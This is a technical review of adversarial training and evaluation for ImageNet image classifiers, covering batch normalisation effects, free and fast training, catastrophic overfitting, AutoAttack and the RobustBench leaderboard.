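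The 3.2% in the table is close to the earlier 3.9% result, but the two attacks are very different. Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps. Under a 10-step attack, Xie and Yuille's network trained on mixed batches with 10-step attacks kept 56.6% accuracy, more than any of the all-adversarial networks in the table. Mixed batches and short training attacks can therefore explain why a network fails against a long attack, but not why the 3.9% network failed against a short one.

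Other settings do not obviously explain it either. Xie and Yuille used logit pairing and the original settings to train a ResNet-101, which scored 38.1% under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. They then changed the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the attack's starting points and the number of GPUs, but accuracy under the 2,000-step attack stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%. It rose to 23.0% only when they trained with 30 attack steps.

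They did not test Inception v3, and they could not recreate the original set of eight attacks because its description was too vague. Either could explain the 3.9%, but this is a guess. The network seems the less likely cause, because Kannan and colleagues got similar results with pairing on Inception v3 and ResNet-101.

Tests with few attack steps would also have led researchers to choose the wrong recipe. With 30-step training, the mixed-batch network had 78.0% clean accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the all-adversarial one. It was also more accurate under a 10-step attack (56.2% against 52.5%) and a 20-step attack (53.0% against 50.0%). It was less accurate at 100 steps (35.6% against 41.7%), and at 2,000 steps it had about half the other network's accuracy.

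### Clean and adversarial averages

Xie and Yuille traced the trouble with mixed batches to batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal x to

(x − μ) / σ

where μ is the signal's mean and σ is its standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch. During testing, it uses running averages stored from training.

If a signal averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, and half of each batch is clean, the stored mean will be about 2, which is wrong for both. Xie and Yuille found that adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean ones in the layers they examined. They proposed that the two kinds of image come from different distributions, and that a mixture of them is hard for a network to normalise.

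The last column of the table supports this, because separate averages restored most of the lost robustness. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image individually, worked just as well. A network with group normalisation that was trained on mixed batches with 30-step attacks had 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack.

Separate averages have a practical drawback, because images in deployment are not labeled as clean or adversarial. Xie and Yuille's network had 79.3% clean accuracy with the averages for clean images, but 64.4% with the averages for adversarial images, which it needed to reach the 38.3% robust accuracy in the table.

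The idea of separate averages came from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which used adversarial images to raise clean accuracy and hypothesised a mismatch between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports clearly different averages for the two kinds of image. The experiments give good evidence that shared normalisation causes the loss of robustness at ε = 16/255, but they do not explain why mixed-batch networks do so well against short attacks. The problem also depends on the size of the perturbation, since Xie and Yuille found that networks trained on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalisation could withstand strong attacks at ε = 8/255.

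Xie and Yuille found another improvement that needed no new layers. In the last 10 passes of training, they normalised with the stored averages, as the network does in testing. This raised the plain ResNet-152's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2%, almost the same as adding denoising blocks. With this change, batches of 512 to 8,192 images all gave between 41.9% and 43.3%, so the batch of 4,096 was useful for speed but not essential for robustness. Depth helped more, with a ResNet-638 reaching 46.7%.

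### Attacks that accept any wrong class

All the white-box results so far come from attacks with random targets. Zoran and colleagues defend this choice much as Kannan and colleagues do, arguing that untargeted attacks can produce less meaningful errors. But Athalye and colleagues had written that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran untargeted attacks on the two ResNet-152 networks that Xie and colleagues had released. At ε = 4/255, they trained their own versions of both. They also tested a new method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR). All the figures are for the first 1,000 test images:

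| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Success rate of random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, as released | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising, as released | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Plain, retrained | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising, retrained | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

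At 16/255, the released networks kept only about a tenth of their correct answers under untargeted attack, compared with nearly two-thirds under the 2,000-step attack with random targets. The advantage of the denoising blocks also shrank to 12 images in 1,000, and at 4/255 the denoising network did slightly worse than the plain one, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Zoran and colleagues give the same untargeted figures for these networks, so their table is not an independent measurement. Their own network, which examines each image in several steps, had 46.1% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with random targets, higher than the denoising network's, but only 9.8% under an untargeted attack at 16/255.

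The gap between the two kinds of attack is even clearer at 4/255. An untargeted attack reduced the plain network's accuracy by 29.5 points, while a random-target attack of the same size almost never produced its target class. The random-target result alone could therefore make the network seem nearly immune. Some of the errors may be confusions between similar classes, but the accuracy figures do not separate these from serious mistakes.

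In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) also ran untargeted white-box attacks on the released denoising network, over a range of perturbation limits. The network was the most robust of the eight ImageNet models they tested, and they took this as evidence that PGD training works on ImageNet. But the comparison was not very demanding, because one of the other models had no defence and several used methods that earlier attacks had already broken.

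### Training for a smoother loss

LLR did best at 4/255 and took much less computation. It is based on what Qin and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a highly irregular loss near each image and 0% robust accuracy under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, the loss was close to linear and robust accuracy was about 46%.

They therefore measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction. Writing L(x) for the loss on image x,

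γ(ε, x) = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

Suppose the loss on a clean image is 0.5 and the gradient predicts that a certain perturbation will add 0.3. If the actual loss after the perturbation is 2.0, its departure from the prediction is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The largest departure for any allowed perturbation is γ. No allowed perturbation δ can therefore raise the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ, so training that makes both terms small limits how much an attacker can raise the loss.

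LLR adds these two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. Training only approximates γ, using two gradient steps at ε = 4/255, so the bound is not a certificate. With those two steps, LLR beat 30-step adversarial training by 7.3 points under the untargeted attack. On 128 Google TPU cores, LLR took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training.

At 16/255, LLR used 10 steps and did no better than the released networks, with much lower clean accuracy. LLR does not train against a chosen wrong class, so this is some evidence that random-target training was not the only reason the released networks did poorly against untargeted attacks.

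Qin and colleagues suspected that 16/255 is too large a limit. In the altered images, they saw what appeared to be parts of objects from other classes laid over the original picture. Zoran and colleagues also asked whether a perturbation should still count as adversarial if the image has come to look like the target class. If people would also change their answer, we shouldn't expect a network to keep the original label. But neither group tested this with human viewers, and a visible perturbation can still leave the original object easy to recognise.

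## Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

The 30-step recipe worked on ImageNet but needed 128 GPUs. In 2019 and 2020, two groups trained robust ImageNet networks on four GPUs in half a day to about two days, though the networks were robust only to perturbations of a few intensity levels on the 0–255 scale. Both groups saved compute by using very few attack steps, but a network trained this way can lose all its robustness within minutes during training.

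### Two gradients from one backward pass

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. By the time it has produced the gradient for the first layer's weights, it needs only one more layer of work to produce the gradient for the image. Ordinary adversarial training computes image gradients in separate passes, and uses each of those passes only for the attack. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients from every pass, and call the method "free" adversarial training. For a batch x with perturbation δ, they compute the loss at x + δ and then make two updates from the same backward pass:

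θ ← θ − τ · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

Here τ is the learning rate, and both gradients use the weights from before the update. Each update gives only one attack step, so the trainer uses the same batch m times in a row. To keep the total work constant, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m. The last perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

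More replays (m) give the attack more steps, but the network trains on fewer new batches. With a ResNet-50 at ε = 2/255, robust accuracy under an untargeted 100-step PGD attack was 36.3% for m = 2, 43.4% for m = 4 and 40.0% for m = 8. Clean accuracy fell as m increased, from 71.2% to 64.4% and then 58.1%. Robust accuracy was almost identical under 50 and 100 attack steps, so the attack had probably converged.

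At ε = 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with ordinary adversarial training on 2-step PGD, using a ResNet-50 and four P100 GPUs for both. Free training with m = 4 took 3,016 minutes (about 50 hours) and reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while the 2-step method took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.3%. A free-trained ResNet-152 reached 36.0% in roughly 2.4 times as long as the free-trained ResNet-50, which is still about 30% less time than the 2-step run. A developer with limited computing power might therefore do as well with a bigger network as with a stronger training attack, but the bigger network also needs more computation to run after training.

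### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why free training worked when plain FGSM training did not, even though both take steps of size ε. They noticed that free training starts each attack from the previous perturbation, and suspected that any non-zero starting perturbation would work. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training from the clean image gave 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from random noise gave 44.0%.

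The "fast" method draws each value of the perturbation δ uniformly between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to the same range. With ε = 4, a value that starts at −3 and moves up by 5 ends at +2, while one that starts at +1 reaches 6 and is clipped to 4. The randomised attack of Tramèr and colleagues leaves every value at −ε, 0 or ε. In ten MNIST runs, training with that attack averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The fast method averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

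On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also borrowed tricks from a competition for quick ordinary training. They made only 15 passes through the data: six with images resized to 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels and three with the entire image. They did much of the arithmetic at half precision. These are their results for ResNet-50 on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, under untargeted 50-step PGD with 10 restarts:

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
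|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

The table makes the fast method look slightly better than it is, because half precision alone would have cut free training to 38.8 hours. Free training also had 3.5 to 5 points higher clean accuracy.

Wong and colleagues say their fast method is as effective as PGD training. Their MNIST results support this well. They calculated the exact robustness of small networks at ε = 0.1 and found 96.8% for the fast method and 96.7% for PGD. On ImageNet they compared the fast method only with free training. The 2-step network of Shafahi and colleagues scored about six points higher than the fast network at ε = 4/255. It was tested under an attack with more steps but no restarts, though restarts had made almost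 no difference to the scores of the fast and free networks.

### The cost of each recipe

Counting each attack step as one ordinary training update puts the recipes on a common scale:

| Recipe | Network | Passes through the data | Cost in ordinary passes | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-step PGD | ResNet-152 | 110 | 110 × 31 = 3,410 | 128 V100s, 52 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | ResNet-50 | 23 | 23 × 4 = 92 | 4 P100s, 50 hours |
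| Fast | ResNet-50 | 15 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 4 RTX 2080 Tis, 12 hours |

The totals are 6,656, about 201 and about 49 GPU-hours. The GPUs differ, and ResNet-152 accounts for a factor of about 2.4 in the difference, but most of the saving comes from fewer attack steps and fewer passes.

The 30-step networks were trained for ε = 16/255, so their published accuracy cannot be compared with that of the free-trained networks. A rough comparison is possible with the plain ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues retrained at 4/255, though the attacks and test images were not the same. The free-trained ResNet-152 had 64.4% clean accuracy, about five points lower than the retrained network, and 36.0% accuracy under attack, about four points lower.

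### How a network collapses

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often goes well for many epochs and then fails abruptly, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such failure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

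As in the 2016 ImageNet network, the cause is that training lowers the loss only where the single step lands. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 0.5 at the clean image, climbs to 4 after a change of 4, and falls to 0.2 after a change of 8. FGSM lands at 8 and returns an easier example than the clean image, while PGD with steps of 2 finds the peak at 4. Training on the easy example does not flatten the peak, and *SORA* argues that it makes the distortion worse.

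Tests on collapsed networks are consistent with this explanation. *SORA* describes a collapsed network whose accuracy against FGSM was low at a step size of 2/255 but high at 6/255. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations were mostly near the limits of the allowed range on a network that had not collapsed, but were more often in between on a collapsed one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, the loss became much closer to linear again.

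Catastrophic overfitting doesn't show up in a training log that records only the loss, clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved CIFAR-10 networks every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged weights stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow back to the robust weights.

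Wong and colleagues recommend running 5-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch, which takes little compute, and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. In one run, stopping early gave 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero, but clean accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 85.2% at the end of the full run.

A check that uses too little compute can miss catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a 3-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% on a network that 10-step PGD had already broken. Even the 10-step check missed one case, in which accuracy on the validation images stayed high although the network had lost its robustness on the test images.

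### Gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which they set every perturbation value to −ε or +ε, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

They proposed that random starts help because they make the perturbation shorter. When the random start and the step move a pixel in opposite directions, the pixel's total change ends up below the limit. At ε = 8/255, the fast method's perturbations are on average about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with that FGSM step gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts (both with early stopping). But shortening the perturbation only postpones catastrophic overfitting to a larger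 ε. On CIFAR-10, the fast method worked up to ε = 9/255 and fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

Their own cure, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is random noise within the limit and λ sets the penalty's weight. If the loss is linear throughout the allowed region, the two gradients are identical, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. In the collapse described above, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the clean image had become almost useless as a guide to the gradient nearby.

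Reducing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. FGSM training takes about two ordinary passes, so GradAlign takes about six. Training on 2-step PGD takes about three, and it did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (48.4% against 47.6%). GradAlign is easier to justify at 16/255, where it reached 28.9% and 2-step PGD averaged 9.9% because it sometimes collapsed too. Training on 10-step PGD reached 33.2% there, but it takes about eleven passes.

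The results on ImageNet were unexpected. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50 with Wong and colleagues' schedule and attacked it with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| ε | Plain FGSM | FGSM with random start | FGSM with GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

Plain FGSM training, which had failed badly at 16/255 in 2016, did not collapse at any of these limits. The only collapse came with the random start, after about three epochs, which is the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. The table seems to report one run per cell, so the 0.1% could be bad luck. Still, it shows that the random start isn't necessary at small limits on ImageNet and doesn't reliably prevent collapse at 6/255.

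### Is one-step training stable now?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 prevented collapse in their papers' own tests, which mostly used small images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes an adaptive form of FGSM that adds 2% to training compute. With a noisy start and an extra loss term, it reaches 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule and none of four did with it, though Pan notes that four successes are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the replacement matters a great deal. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 led to 7.9%. The rule never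 triggered on Tiny ImageNet, so the 20.5% robust accuracy there isn't evidence that it would stop a collapse in a larger network.

*SORA* comes closer to ImageNet. It compares the gradient used for the attack with the image gradient from the following weight update, which is nearly free for the reason that free training is. In one CIFAR-10 run, the agreement between them began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The method then sets the maximum step for the next batch to

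α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

where v is a running measure of agreement that equals 1 when the loss is linear. At v = 0.5 the maximum is 0.04, or about 10/255, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. Each colour value gets a random step between zero and this maximum.

On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a small PreActResNet-18 trained this way at ε = 8/255 reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training reached 0.0%, and N-FGSM, which uses larger random starts without clipping, reached 15.5%. Stability on one image set doesn't reliably predict stability on another. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM reached only 1.9%, while SORA reached 35.5%.

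On full ImageNet at 4/255, one-step training can be stable and still be clearly worse than multi-step training. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, compared both with a method of their own on 5,000 validation images:

| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet-50-2, clean | Wide ResNet-50-2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55.6% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 28.1% |
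| Standard adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 65.5% | 35.9% | 68.9% | 39.6% |

The fast ResNet-50 was more than 8 points behind standard adversarial training on both measures. It had not collapsed, and its score shows no particular sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 4.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, close to the standard network's 4.2-point drop. The short schedule may explain part of the gap, because the two networks differed in both the number of attack steps and the amount of training.

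The Generalist method trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial ones, keeps a running average of their weights, and periodically copies the average back to both. Wang and colleagues used only three PGD steps on ImageNet to reduce computation, but they also doubled the number of epochs and trained two networks. On ResNet-50, the method gained 0.9 points over standard training under AutoAttack, or 46 of the 5,000 images. Some of that gain may come from averaging weights. In Pan's CIFAR-10 comparison, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ordinary PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%.

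## AutoAttack and the RobustBench table for ImageNet

By early 2020, researchers had tested robust ImageNet networks with 10 to 2,000 attack steps, with random target classes or no target, and with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Scores from different papers were rarely comparable, and the people who designed a defence usually chose the attack settings too. That year Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The public ranking RobustBench adopted it as the standard test. The leading model in RobustBench's ImageNet table has 59.68% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

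### An automatic step size

Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues could test robustness poorly. They blamed PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and the habit of relying on one kind of attack.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), takes a normal PGD step and blends it with the previous movement:

z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

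xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The step size η starts at 2ε (8 when ε = 4), the full width of the range in which the attack may change each colour value. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if η did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. The attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

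This guards against a badly chosen step size, which had made networks trained with logit pairing look much more robust than they were. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which the largest fixed step size worked best.

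### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy loss can fail when a network is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the true class. If p_y is 1 and every other probability is 0, the whole gradient is zero.

In the earlier example, the network gave a picture of a dog logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car". Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the network's decision unchanged, but the probability of "cat" falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use cannot represent anything so small, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made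 PGD much more effective.

The second attack in AutoAttack is APGD with a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

Here t is the class the attacker is aiming for, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Suppose the dog picture has a fourth class with a logit of 0, and the target is "cat". The loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/500, which is still −0.6. The loss becomes positive when the target class's logit exceeds the true class's.

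AutoAttack runs this attack nine times, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and counts any wrong answer as a success. The test is therefore untargeted, even though parts of it aim at particular classes. On ImageNet, a randomly chosen target has less than a 1% chance of being one of those nine, which helps explain why models had such high accuracies under random-target attacks.

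The choice of loss made more difference than the automatic step size. APGD reduced average accuracy across the 43 models to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss. The most successful fixed-step version of PGD reduced it to 54.84% and 50.47%, respectively.

### FAB and Square

The third attack, fast adaptive boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It treats the network as linear near the current image and calculates the nearest point at which the target class and the true class would have equal logits. If the two logits are 3 apart, and moving every colour value by 1 in the most useful direction would close the gap by 0.6, reaching that point means moving every colour value by 5. FAB moves towards the point while staying close to the original image, then repeats the calculation with new gradients. The attack succeeds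 if it finds an adversarial example within ε.

FAB does not maximise a loss within ε, so it may find adversarial examples when both versions of APGD fail, but it still needs useful gradients. Square, the fourth attack, needs only the network's output scores, so it guards against gradient masking, which can defeat the other three. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if it helps the attack, repeating this over 5,000 attempts with progressively smaller squares.

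The attacks run in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that survives all four has undergone 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy loss, 900 of APGD with the targeted loss, 900 of FAB and 5,000 Square queries.

### How far published accuracies fell

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but one or two cases (they give both counts), and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

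Adversarially trained ImageNet networks lose much less. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four of them on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
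| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a long untargeted PGD test had given roughly the right accuracy for networks trained on multi-step attacks. The gap was larger for the less robust networks, so PGD alone would slightly understate the differences in robustness among the networks.

### Which of the four attacks matter

Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (2025), added AutoAttack's components one at a time and measured the effect on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of their models had adversarial training. The fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the share of images on which the attacks succeeded at ε = 8/255, and the running time for the WideResNet:

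| Attacks used | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 | Time (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 74 s |
| + APGD, targeted loss | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 556 s |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 1,258 s |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 2,449 s |

On the adversarially trained models, the two versions of APGD broke practically every image that the full AutoAttack suite broke. FAB and Square took 77% of the running time on the WideResNet and broke no further images. Melis and colleagues concluded that the extra computation is not worthwhile for standard robust models.

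That advice is reasonable for comparing ordinary adversarially trained networks, but someone evaluating a new defence does not know in advance whether it masks gradients. On the sparse ResNet-18, leaving out Square would have overstated robust accuracy by 11 points. FAB is harder to justify on these figures, since it added nothing even on that network. The order of the attacks puts FAB at a disadvantage, though, because it runs only on images that APGD has failed to break.

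The result may not fully hold on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so the targeted version of APGD can target all of them. On ImageNet it targets nine of 999, which leaves more adversarial examples for the other attacks to find.

### Entry rules and the warning flag

A fixed test works only if defences don't disable the attacks in it. *RobustBench* accepts a model only if its gradients with respect to the input are in general non-zero, it gives the same output every time it processes the same image, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop when it classifies. These rules exclude most of the designs that Athalye and colleagues found to obfuscate gradients.

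The rules also exclude some defences that might work, including many that purify images before classification, so a defence's absence from the table is not evidence that it is weak. The organisers accepted this bias because they knew of no reliable standard test for such defences, and they promised to relax the rules if one appeared.

Each entry needs a public paper, and the model's designers must share the trained weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. They also welcome attacks designed for a particular model. If one of these gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the website shows that figure in a separate column as the "best known" robust accuracy.

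AutoAttack prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (10 of 5,000 images) after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers added this warning after testing k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

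The flag is useful, but its absence is weak evidence that the test was sound. Square is usually a much weaker attack than APGD on a robust model, so mild gradient masking could make APGD miss adversarial examples for a few percent of images, and Square could miss them too.

### The ImageNet ranking

RobustBench tests ImageNet models under ℓ∞ at ε = 4/255, and its published *RobustBench* instructions use 5,000 validation images. PyPI, the main index of Python software, carried this version of the table in May 2026:

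| Rank | Entry | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Paper dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | December 2023 |
| 2 | Comprehensive Study | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | February 2023 |
| 3 | MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% | June 2024 |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% | August 2024 |
| 5 | Comprehensive Study | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% | February 2023 |
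| 24 | Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 2020 |
| 28 | Fast adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 2020 |
| 30 | Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% | – |

Swin-L is a large transformer and ConvNeXt-L a large convolutional network, each with almost 200 million parameters. MIMIR first trains the network to reconstruct partly hidden images, then trains it adversarially. "Comprehensive Study" is short for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, which used long adversarial training with strong data augmentation. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate ordinary one, which gives it the highest clean accuracy in the table.

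These results are much stronger evidence that adversarial training works on ImageNet than any of the accuracies reported in 2018. The attack is untargeted, the same for every model, and run by people who did not design the defences. Under attack, the leading model still correctly classifies about three-quarters of the images it gets right without one. But the perturbation limit is a quarter of the 16/255 used in the early ImageNet experiments, so the table does not show that anyone has solved the original problem.

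Small differences in rank mean little. The top two models differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images. Each score has a margin of error of about ±1.4 points from sampling alone, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise. The Comprehensive Study's Swin-L has 59.56% accuracy in this table but 62.3% on the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues list. A new model tested on a different sample could therefore seem to set a record without being more robust.

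The ranking is also dated. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. The ImageNet table still had not changed in May 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. The table is missing at least one stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, more than 11 points above the listed leader.

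### Does MeanSparse improve robustness?

Two of the top six ImageNet entries use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. For each internal signal, it replaces values close to the signal's average with the average. If the average is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while 2.4 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to ordinary classification but help an attacker.

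This operation has the same weakness as rounding colour values, because its gradient is zero for any signal close to its average. Gradients still pass through for many other signals, so the network as a whole has non-zero gradients and can satisfy RobustBench's first rule. AutoAttack still runs, but without all the gradient information it needs.

An attacker can get round this with BPDA, for example by ignoring MeanSparse on the backward pass. RobustBench lists results for APGD with BPDA on CIFAR-10, and its RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 does the same. The table below compares these with the results for the original networks, and adds the ImageNet figures from PyPI and Bunzel:

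| Image set and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse seemed to add 1.0 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack the modified networks all did slightly worse than the originals. RobustBench does not identify the attack behind the 58.92% on its ImageNet list, but its CIFAR figures were obtained with BPDA, so the ImageNet figure probably was too. The ConvNeXt-L version also scores below its original network, at 58.22% compared with 58.48%.

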